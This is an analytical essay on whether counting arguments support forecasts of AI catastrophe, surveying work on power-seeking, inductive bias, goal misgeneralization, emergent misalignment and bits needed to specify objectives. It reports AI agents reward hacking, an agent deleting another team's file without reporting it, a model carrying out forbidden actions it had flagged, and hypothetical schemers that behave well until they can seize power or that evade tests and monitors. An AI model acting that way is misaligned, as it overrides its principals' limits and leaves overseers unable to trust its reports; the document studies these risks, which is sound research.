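Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems leave out most of what a forecast of catastrophe needs. Such a forecast would have to show that power is useful for most goals, that AIs will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

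His most telling objection to counting uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Some of the theorems imply that AIs tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state with no further options. Dreamland replaces that state with a huge network of harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which an AI can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, the AI would prefer to go there under most rearrangements of its goals.

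A sensible AI would surely see all those states in Dreamland as much the same. If we trusted the count instead, we could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if the AI sees the states as much the same, the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't let us infer that the AI will avoid it. We can't count an AI's options correctly until we know which differences it cares about, and the count was supposed to work without that knowledge.

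Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent by rearranging the values it gives to outcomes. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the values he gives these four outcomes, 18 put a crime first. His upbringing was never likely to produce those 18, so he isn't lucky to have avoided them, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

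This is a good argument about Thorstad himself, but we know a lot about how people come to have their values. He extends it to a superintelligence, which he expects to work out, even from imperfect training data, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. An AI could understand this and not care. The dispute is over whether training makes it care, and Thorstad accepts that this depends on how and in what environment an AI learns.

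Turner himself has rejected his theorems as evidence about real AIs. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites two of his own papers, including the one with Tadepalli. He now objects that a reward in modern training mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and needn't be the network's goal. Turner and Tadepalli had already allowed for this to some extent by treating the reward as a setting of the training process and studying the behaviour that results. But they still gave equal weight to settings that developers would choose and settings that no one would.

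### Do almost all measures make friendly goals rare?

A defender of counting can accept that no single measure is correct and still argue that friendly goals are rare under almost any reasonable one, unless somebody adds a lot of specific information to favour friendliness. A participant in the LessWrong debate of May 2026 made this reply to the critic who had compared counts of goals to a Mercator map, while granting that we are uncertain which measure applies. The critic answered that this is just another counting argument, which counts measures instead of goals.

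Both of them have a point. The defender's claim can be proved for a case with 1,000 possible goals, ten of them friendly. Across all the ways to distribute probability among these goals, any average that treats the goals alike makes them equally likely, as with the states of the ten-switch room. The friendly goals together therefore have an average probability of 1%. At most 2% of the distributions can give them a probability of a half or more, since otherwise the average would be above 1%.

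But treating the goals alike applies the principle of indifference again, this time to distributions over goals. If we gave more weight to distributions that resemble the results of real training, the average could be anything from 0 to 1. Restricting the claim to "reasonable" measures doesn't help much either. If a reasonable measure is one that contains no specific information about friendliness, the conclusion is nearly true by definition, and the distribution that real training produces may not be reasonable in that sense.

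The remark about specific information is the stronger part of the reply. By the factor-K bound, a distribution that gives a 1,000-bit target a probability of a half must differ from the original by a factor of at least 2^999. So a process that reliably produces a good result can't be almost the same as the baseline, but neither can one that reliably produces an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

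The defender gave some figures to show how a count might fit into a forecast, and stressed that they were the first numbers that came to mind. A random neural network that happened to be superintelligent might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly, or about 33,000 bits. Starting from a network trained on human text might raise the chance to around 20%, and further training might raise it to perhaps 50%. The defender acknowledged that the final probability depends almost entirely on how training changes the odds. A starting estimate of 3,000 or 300,000 bits could lead to the same 50%.

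The critic offered a parallel from biology. Evolution readily produces legs because they are useful to animals that have to get around on land. Yet of the possible genomes for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain. Someone who knew only how rare those genomes are might expect intelligent animals to have no legs.

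Friendly AIs may be rare even among *capable* ones, an objection that the examples of cars and proteins leave open. The parallel with legs answers it, because genomes that produce legs are also rare among the possible genomes of capable creatures, yet legs became common. But they did so because they helped their owners survive and reproduce, and it isn't obvious that friendliness would help an AI score well in training more than a convincing imitation of it would. Whales are at least as intelligent as mice and descend from four-legged animals, but they lost their hind legs after moving into the sea. The set of possible genomes was the same on land and in the sea, but different bodies did well in each. The critic conceded that nobody really knows how hard it is to create a training process that favours sparing humanity as reliably as life on land favours legs.

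## What do trained networks show about the distribution that matters?

Researchers who train many networks and examine the results are sampling the training process directly, so they don't have to choose a reference distribution to stand in for it.

### Learning to add

Belrose and Pope argue that counting would wrongly lead us to expect networks to memorise. They use an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 100 million pairs, and there are 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. Writing one of them down takes roughly 179 megabytes.

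The training data contained only 992 pairs. A function that gets all of them right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the data. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of these would get more than half of the new sums right, but the answer was too small for their software. Using its logarithm, which is easier to find, gives a target about 614 million bits narrow if every function that fits is equally likely. Yet trained networks do generalise to new sums.

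With suitable training settings, wider networks usually do better on new examples than narrow ones and never do worse. This is also contrary to what we would expect from counting functions, because a larger network can represent more functions and most of the extra ones are bad.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They "poisoned" some networks by adding a term to the training score that rewards failure on a second set of examples. The poisoned networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% right on new examples, where guessing would get 50%. An ordinarily trained network was perfect on the training data and got 98.5% right on new examples. Many of the poisoned networks lay close to the path that ordinary training took through parameter space.

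So ordinary training avoids a great many bad solutions, but training can still find them when it rewards them. The poisoned networks could represent the same functions as the ordinary ones, and only the training score was different.

### Weighing functions by volume

Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, as many of Hubinger's programs could. We can therefore weight each function by the share of settings that produce it.

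A single artificial neuron is small enough to work out in full. Suppose it has two inputs, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). It multiplies the first input by one parameter and the second by another, adds a third parameter, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. There are 16 possible functions from two such inputs to yes or no. If we draw each parameter evenly from between −1 and 1, they turn up with very different frequencies:

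| What the function does | Functions | Share if all 16 count equally | Share of parameter settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 2 | 12.5% | 54.2% |
| Depends on only one input | 4 | 25% | 16.7% |
| Treats "both on" differently from the rest | 2 | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Treats one of the other three combinations differently | 6 | 37.5% | 25% |
| Depends on whether the inputs match | 2 | 12.5% | 0% |

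The two simplest functions take up more than half of the space, and no setting produces the last two. This skew toward simple functions comes from the neuron's structure. It is an example of **inductive bias**, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the **volume hypothesis**, which says that large networks generalise because good solutions fill more of parameter space than bad ones that fit the same data, so training is more likely to end up at a good one. They tested this with Guess & Check, which draws parameters at random until a network happens to fit the training data. On very simple tasks, the networks it found generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent can't be the only reason networks generalise, at least on those tasks.

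For *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly. They then recorded each network's answers to a set of test inputs and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared. Their results support the idea that gradient descent finds a given function about as often as that function appears among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data.

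### How improbable is a trained language model?

Guess & Check is hopeless for a language model, as an estimate by Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, makes clear. They asked how likely it is that random starting parameters would already behave like a particular trained network. Their method has three steps:

1. Begin at the trained network's parameters and choose a random direction.
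2. Move in that direction until the network's predictions differ noticeably from the original ones. The threshold is an average relative entropy of 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits.
3. Repeat this for many directions, and use the distances to estimate what share of the starting distribution lies inside the region.

The region is very long in a few directions and short in most, so a random direction nearly always misses the long ones. The simple estimate is therefore usually too small by a factor with millions of digits. Scherlis and Belrose correct part of this error by using information from the training algorithm to sample the longer directions more often. Their method is extremely unlikely to overestimate the true share by much, but it could still underestimate it.

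For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. That is about as likely as picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

That figure is for the one network that training happened to produce. Many other networks would have been equally good language models, so the set of all good ones is a wider target. It must still be far too narrow to hit by drawing parameters at random, yet developers routinely hit it by training.

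Comparing ordinary networks with poisoned ones gives better evidence of what training favours, because both kinds fit the training data. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters both normally and with poisoning. The poisoned network filled a larger region for much of training. After about 30,000 steps, it began to do much worse on new images, and its region became smaller than the ordinary network's. This is what the volume hypothesis predicts, although Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

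They also give a formula that separates the contribution of volume from that of training. Let A and B be two sets of networks that score about equally well in training. Let V be the share of the starting distribution inside a set, and let C be the average factor by which training has concentrated probability there. Then

log2(P(A)/P(B)) = log2(V(A)/V(B)) + log2(C(A)/C(B)).

Suppose that networks with acceptable goals are 1,024 times less probable under the starting distribution than networks with unacceptable ones. The first term is then −10 bits. If training raises the probability of acceptable networks by a factor of 4,096 relative to unacceptable ones, the second term is 12 bits. The sum is 2 bits, so acceptable networks end up four times as probable as unacceptable ones.

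In the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, the second term is zero whenever the two sets fit the training data equally well. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, but they find weaker forms reasonable, including one in which the first term is larger than the second. They also suggest that popular training algorithms such as Adam partly offset the effect of simple functions' extra volume, which could explain why these algorithms are fast but often generalise worse.

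Nobody has measured either term for acceptable and unacceptable goals. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the share of starting points that lead to a given behaviour after training. That share would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces the behaviour, which both sides of the argument about counting goals need to know.

### When several goals fit

The addition network succeeded on new sums of the same kind as those it was trained on, which doesn't tell us how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns to detect cows from pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may do very well on new pictures of grassy fields but miss a cow standing on sand, because it learned to rely on the background.

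Something similar happened with goals when Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. According to a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. The AI kept its skill at the game but used it to pursue something its trainers didn't intend, which researchers call **goal misgeneralization**.

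The neuron can show how training can fail to distinguish two goals in this way. Its first input is on when there is a coin, and its second is on when there is a right-hand wall. We train it to answer "yes" when both are present and "no" when neither is. Four rules fit these examples: follow the coin, follow the wall, require both, or accept either. If we draw random parameters and keep only the settings that fit, the rule that requires both has probability 1/7 and each of the others has probability 2/7. If we add a training example in which the answer is "no" for a wall without a coin, this rules out following the wall and accepting either, so the probability of following the coin rises to 2/3.

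Putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of training episodes also fixed CoinRun. The commenter points out that this might not have worked, because astronomically many strange rules would also fit the new episodes, but the AI learned the intended one. This suggests that the wrong goals to worry about are a few simple ones that correlate with the right goal in training, not a random sample of everything that fits.

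The repair depended on someone noticing that the coin and the wall always appeared together. Examples that separate two goals are much harder to include if nobody has thought of the second goal.

Another commenter replied that the unwanted ways of generalising still greatly outweigh the wanted ones, even after we give more weight to those that networks favour. The first asked why the same argument wouldn't also rule out deep learning's successes. For instance, language models taught to follow instructions with English examples also follow instructions in other languages. This is a good objection to a claim that training never gives developers what they want, but it doesn't show how often training will succeed when the desired behaviour is hard to specify or check.

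A third participant thought CoinRun was too simple to test the argument about scheming, because a schemer would collect every coin, wherever the trainers put it. Moving the coin can't distinguish between goals that all lead to the same behaviour. The participant doubted that today's language models fit this picture well and accepted that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

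Belrose and Pope think inductive bias makes scheming unlikely. They describe modern networks as combinations of shallower networks, which would be poorly suited to the long chains of reasoning that a schemer needs. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape.

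Both are reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming, but neither supports a figure as low as 0.1%. A good language model has to reverse its answer when a question changes only by the word "not", and a useful agent has to carry out long plans. If training overcomes these biases for ordinary work, they offer less protection against scheming, as the third participant also argued.

### How far does bad behaviour spread?

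Researchers have found that extra training on one kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, can make a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They call this **emergent misalignment**. At least two solutions fit the training examples. The model could give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same, or it could become malicious in general, which the developers never asked for.

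In *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues built small models that show the effect. The same group investigated its cause in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) and found that a model can learn the narrow solution if training also penalises changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without that penalty, the model tends to learn the broad solution, which fits the examples with a smaller change to the parameters and holds up better when those parameters are randomly altered. A solution that survives such alterations has more nearby parameter settings that also work, so this result fits well with the volume hypothesis.

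The broader, simpler solution isn't always the one people want. A bias towards such solutions leads a network trained on sums to correct addition, but the same kind of bias turns a limited fault into a general one when a model is trained on bad medical advice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar finding by Anthropic from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

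The effect may be less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had responses of different lengths. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. If a detail as minor as length can change the result, it's hard to predict from a description of the training data what a model will learn.

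Good behaviour can generalise too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Teaching a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour in a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test also raised the model's score but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits, so only the advice training changed the model's behaviour more widely.

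Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging overall picture in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. Together with the work on emergent misalignment, this suggests that there is no general rule for whether the effects of training will spread to new situations. Developers have to check each case, and may learn nothing about the ones they don't test.

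### How often do current models cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means **reward hacking**, or passing the check on a task without properly doing the job. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

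The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. If the target is a run without cheating, each model's rate of cheating gives the target's narrowness for that model:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Narrowness of "no cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.01 bits |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 0.06 bits |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 0.12 bits |
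| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 1.03 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 1.43 bits |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. All of them faced the same scenarios, so the number of available ways to cheat can't explain the gap, which must come from the models and therefore largely from how their developers made them. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

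These results suggest that training doesn't always lead to cheating wherever a loophole exists. But two of the models cheated in more than half of their runs, which is equally strong evidence that ordinary commercial training doesn't reliably prevent cheating.

How often a model cheats can also change greatly with its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the share that cheated reached 94% when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

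Vaid then gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of those that had previously seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model's cheating rate is therefore an average over the situations the tester chose, and different situations could produce a very different rate.

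Testers may also miss some of the cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for it in records of other models' reasoning and actions during cybersecurity tests. This monitor can overlook cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Those concerns suggest that a better understanding of the rules would not have been enough to stop it.

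### From measured rates to stronger systems

The rates in the table describe runs of a finished model, whereas the argument about goals concerns which model training will produce. A model that cheats in 0.8% of its runs is not evidence that training has a 0.8% chance of producing a bad model. Suppose that one training run in a hundred yields an AI that would seize power if it could, but behaves well until it has the chance. Tests that offer no such chance would give it the same score as the other 99 AIs. If developers then ran a million copies of it, all of them would have that goal, not just 1% of them.

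Even a low rate of cheating can be a serious problem when agents do a lot of work. If runs are independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. The severity depends on what a single cheat can do. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that even if the rate stays constant, the consequences could grow as models become more capable, because stronger models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

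Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use. A low rate of bad behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about what a model will do elsewhere if the model can recognise the test. If it behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, repeating the test will measure its test behaviour more precisely but won't show how it behaves in real use.

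To make claims about new situations more rigorous, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training an AI on many separate requirements, each with its own examples and passing standard, and then testing it on requirements that were not used in training. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stay comfortable on an open road and another to avoid rare hazards. Good scores for comfort couldn't make up for failures to avoid hazards, as they can when a single average covers all driving.

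They prove how many new requirements a tester needs to estimate how much worse the AI does on the whole population of requirements than on those from its training. They measure error as the average squared amount by which the AI misses the passing standard, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples in total to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or on how many functions it could represent, so a vast space of possible AIs doesn't prevent testing the one that training produced.

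The proof assumes that the new requirements are a random sample of everything the developers care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing a population that captures this is still an open problem. For a much stronger AI, the population would have to include situations in which the AI could permanently escape human control. Testers can simulate such situations, but an AI that recognizes the simulation might not behave as it would in a real situation.

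## How many bits must a designer supply to reach the target?

Suppose an AI will skilfully pursue whatever objective its designer gives it. The designer must then tell it enough about what people want to make an acceptable result likely. Under certain assumptions, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this takes at least some minimum number of bits.

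In their model, a true reward function represents the designer's preferences by scoring each outcome between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent receives a **proxy reward** that only approximates them. It then learns how its environment works and picks the policy (a complete plan of action) with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brings it about.

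### Random policies and random objectives

The theorem compares two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained neural network controlling its joints will almost certainly fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the best average true reward from such a policy the *contemporary value*, because they think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI.

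In the second case, an agent understands its environment very well but pursues an objective chosen without information. Suppose the robot is superintelligent and its objective is to have its camera record the images that a random network scores most highly. It would do everything in its power to produce those images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The *primordial value* is the best average true reward from an objective chosen without information.

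Suppose a random policy leads to an acceptable outcome with probability 0.9, and a random objective does so with probability 2^-20 (about one in a million). The same target is then 0.15 bits narrow under the first distribution and 20 bits narrow under the second.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a safety threshold between the two values. One of their examples is an AI that writes software for an electricity grid. If it submits random code, it will struggle to get any accepted. But a highly skilled AI that earns rewards for preventing outages and passing simulated tests might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so its code still passes. The designer can rule out this trick once somebody has thought of it, but there are too many others to list.

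The theorem assumes a gap between the two values but doesn't prove that one exists. The size of the gap depends on how we draw the random objective, just as Gallow's results depended on his distribution over desires.

### The minimum number of bits

The theorem sets a lower limit on the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, which is the average number of bits the proxy reveals about the true reward. A designer who sends the agent a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits. If the length can vary, the average length can be slightly below the limit, by at most about 25 bits when the limit is nine million.

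The limit also depends on how *attainable* outcomes are. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a skilled agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome and v the safety threshold. Let e be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the same uninformed objective produces. Theorem 1 states that reaching the threshold requires

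bits ≥ (1/a) × [v log2(v/e) + (1 − v) log2((1 − v)/(1 − e))].

The part in square brackets is the relative entropy between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability v and the other with probability e. If v is 0.5 and e is 2^(-20), it is 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the designer must supply at least nine million bits.

| e (random objectives) | Highest attainability | Minimum bits for a threshold of 0.5 |
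|---|---|---|
| 2^(-20) | 1 in 2 | 18 |
| 2^(-20) | 1 in a million | 9 million |
| 2^(-40) | 1 in a million | 19 million |
| 2^(-20) | 1 in a billion | 9 billion |

The number of bits required depends on the logarithm of e, so making e a million times smaller only about doubles it. But making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies it by a thousand. The large numbers therefore come mostly from how hard outcomes are to attain, not from how rare good outcomes are.

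### Why the bits multiply

A simple special case shows where the factor 1/a comes from. Suppose each outcome on an endless list is safe with probability p, independently of the others. Safe outcomes have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Each outcome is also attainable with probability a, whether or not it is safe, and the agent can bring about any attainable outcome it likes. The proof then has four steps:

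1. Sort the outcomes at random into 1/a groups and let the environment pick one group. Only the outcomes in that group are attainable.
2. The agent brings about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy has one favourite in each group.
3. If the proxy contained no information, each favourite would be safe with probability p. Raising that probability to v takes at least as many bits as the relative entropy between the two coins.
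4. The designer has to fix the proxy before the environment picks a group, and facts about one group reveal nothing about the others. The bits for all 1/a groups therefore add up.

The favourites needn't all be equally reliable, but an uneven spread never needs fewer bits for the same average.

Suppose there are four groups, one outcome in 1,024 is safe, and the designer wants to be certain of a safe result. Each group needs 10 bits, the narrowness of the target, so the total is 40 bits. In effect, the designer is writing a contingency plan that names a safe outcome for every situation the agent might face.

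Random policies do better than random objectives in this model only because of how Marklund and colleagues set it up. They assume that few attainable outcomes are safe but that a large share of the policies lead to those outcomes.

### Is nine million bits a lot?

Nine million bits is about 1.1 megabytes, roughly the size of a long novel stored as plain text. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least nine million choices. At ten seconds each, that would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about a dozen people, which a large AI company could afford.

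Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. In their software example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

The terabytes measure the length of a record, but the theorem depends on how rare safe records are. If one record in 2^20 is safe, then by the paper's own calculation it takes 20 bits to identify a safe one, regardless of how long the records are. Counting every possible string of symbols as a record could raise the figure to terabytes, because nearly all strings are gibberish that no working grid would produce.

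### Are the values of different outcomes independent?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the others. Gallow made a similar assumption about Sia's desires, and it is no more plausible here, because similar outcomes usually have similar value.

Assuming independence is also a choice of measure, here over reward functions. It gives nearly all the weight to functions with no pattern from one outcome to the next. It also makes the answer depend on irrelevant detail, as the dials did in the room with ten switches. Adding a useless dial with 1,000 positions that the agent can't control would split every outcome into 1,000 equally likely versions, each a thousandth as attainable as the original. If we treat the versions' rewards as independent, the requirement rises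 from nine million bits to nine billion, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Theorem 2 removes this problem by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The formula stays the same except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. Putting the dial's 1,000 positions into one cell brings the requirement back to nine million bits. But an agent still can't generalise from one cell to another. For example, an agent that learns people dislike blackouts in one city learns nothing about blackouts in the next if the two are in different cells.

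Marklund and colleagues argue that cells are unlikely to reduce the requirement much in practice. If the agent's actions have predictable results, and the outcomes within a cell are always attainable or unattainable together, a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome.

The requirement depends heavily on whether outcomes are attainable in the same environments. If a cell has 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, and they are all attainable in the same environments, the requirement is nine million bits. If they are attainable independently, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand, and the requirement falls to about 9,000 bits. If a cell has a million outcomes and in every environment exactly one of them is attainable, the requirement is only 9 bits.

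The last case seems closest to the software example. The outcome includes the exact words that customers will type next week, which the agent doesn't control. Only one wording will occur, so outcomes with different wordings aren't attainable together. A cell such as "the grid runs normally, whatever the customers type" could be attainable almost everywhere. This removes the reason for expecting the minimum to be astronomical, but it doesn't prove that 9 bits would be enough, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

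The theorems also assume that what is attainable is unrelated to what people value, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. But people have filled the world with things they want, such as hospitals and power stations, so an agent can learn about their preferences by observing it. Marklund and colleagues list such observation as one way an agent could keep learning about the true reward while it works, and so do better.

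In the simple case, continued learning could save almost all the bits. If the designer can wait until the environment has picked its group, only that group matters, and the minimum falls from nine million bits to nine. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have avoided the disaster by asking whether he meant food too.

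Bits don't measure the effort of answering such questions, though. If one in 2^20 attainable outcomes is safe, a person who checked random proposals one at a time would reject about a million before finding a safe one. An agent with a rough idea of what people want would make much better proposals.

### Bits from nothing, or bits given a model

Mutual information also depends on what is known about the true reward before the designer sends a message. Suppose one reward function had a 90% prior probability. An agent that pursued it without any message would usually do well, so the primordial value would be high and the gap between the baselines might disappear.

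A language model trained on human writing has already absorbed a great deal about what people value. Let r* be the true reward, T the text and D the designer's own message. The information in both together is

I(r*; T, D) = I(r*; T) + I(r*; D | T),

where the last term is what the designer adds for an agent that already has the text. If nine million bits were necessary and the text supplied all but 100 of them, the designer would have to add only those 100. Nobody has measured how many bits the text does supply, or how many of them concern the unusual outcomes that only a very capable AI could bring about.

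Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, started a long argument about this with a post in 2023, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. It distinguishes three achievements:

- An AI understands human values.
- People have a function they can use to find out how good an outcome is.
- An AI cares about achieving the outcomes that the function rates highly.

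Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected the first to be the hard part, but he argued that its researchers had expected the second to be hard, and that GPT-4 had shown it was easier than they thought. As evidence of their earlier view, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because its instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and gave reasonable answers when asked which outcomes were good. Barnett expected its successors to serve as an adequate "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

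Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into an AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions.

Participants in the debate also disagreed about how many bits it takes to point to human values. One argument was that a very short instruction is enough if a program can ask a language model what is good. One participant objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and it doesn't solve the problem. Another thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and knows little about its situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge.

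Hubinger pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to point to, including the bad ones. If it takes 30 bits to point to human values and 20 to point to some rival goal, a rule that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit makes the rival 1,024 times more probable. That ratio depends only on the 10-bit difference, which a better model doesn't necessarily reduce.

Barnett and Yudkowsky were largely discussing different steps. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues concern Barnett's step, because they assume that the agent will pursue whatever proxy it receives. If a language model already supplies most of the necessary bits, the theorems are much less worrying. But they don't address Yudkowsky's doubt that developers can make an AI pursue the objective they choose.

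### A good judge may be a bad objective

Even an accurate proxy can fail when an agent maximises it. Van Roy describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal only through an unpleasant intermediate step. Suppose the agent has to wait about 100 turns for each attempt, loses 1 point at the intermediate step, and then gains 1,000 at the goal. Its net gain is 999 points every 102 turns, or about 9.8 per turn.

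Now suppose the proxy is right except that it awards 50 points for the intermediate step, because that step leads somewhere good. The agent earns 50 proxy points per turn if it stays there forever, compared with about 10 if it continues to the goal. It therefore stays, and the true reward is −1 per turn, the worst possible.

People's choices can produce this error because people tend to favour situations that will lead to something good. In one experiment, researchers trained a reward function on people's choices between short clips of *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained with that reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and got stuck at the top.

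One response is to aim for safe actions instead of perfect outcomes. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that safety will depend mostly on AIs' motivation to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour, and less on whether they want the same long-term outcomes as people do. This motivation needn't resemble a human one, as long as the AI behaves safely whenever a dangerous opportunity arises. The theorems don't cover motivations like this, because they assume a reward that depends only on outcomes.

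Aiming at actions is limiting because people want advanced AI partly to do things they don't know how to do. A designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing which actions lead to a cure. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to an AI that was trained on outcome rewards but no longer learns once in use. Such a system might behave as if it were maximising something, even though it isn't doing so explicitly.

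### Optimising less

The alternative to supplying more bits is to put less pressure on the proxy. Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues considers an agent that balances the expected proxy reward against the relative entropy of its choices from a default distribution. That distribution, P0, gives equal weight to all the best uninformed policies. The solution multiplies the default probability of each policy by an exponential factor:

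P(policy) ∝ P0(policy) × e^(λ × expected proxy reward).

At λ = 0 the agent follows the default, and a larger λ means more optimization. By the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy of at most that many bits, combined with some positive λ, will beat the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that some default policies might turn out better than others.

The proof uses a proxy made mostly of random noise, plus the true reward multiplied by a small number η. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially grows at η times the variance in true reward among the default policies. If there are two equally likely policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and η is 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the initial gain is only 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one, and it doesn't specify where a designer should stop increasing λ.

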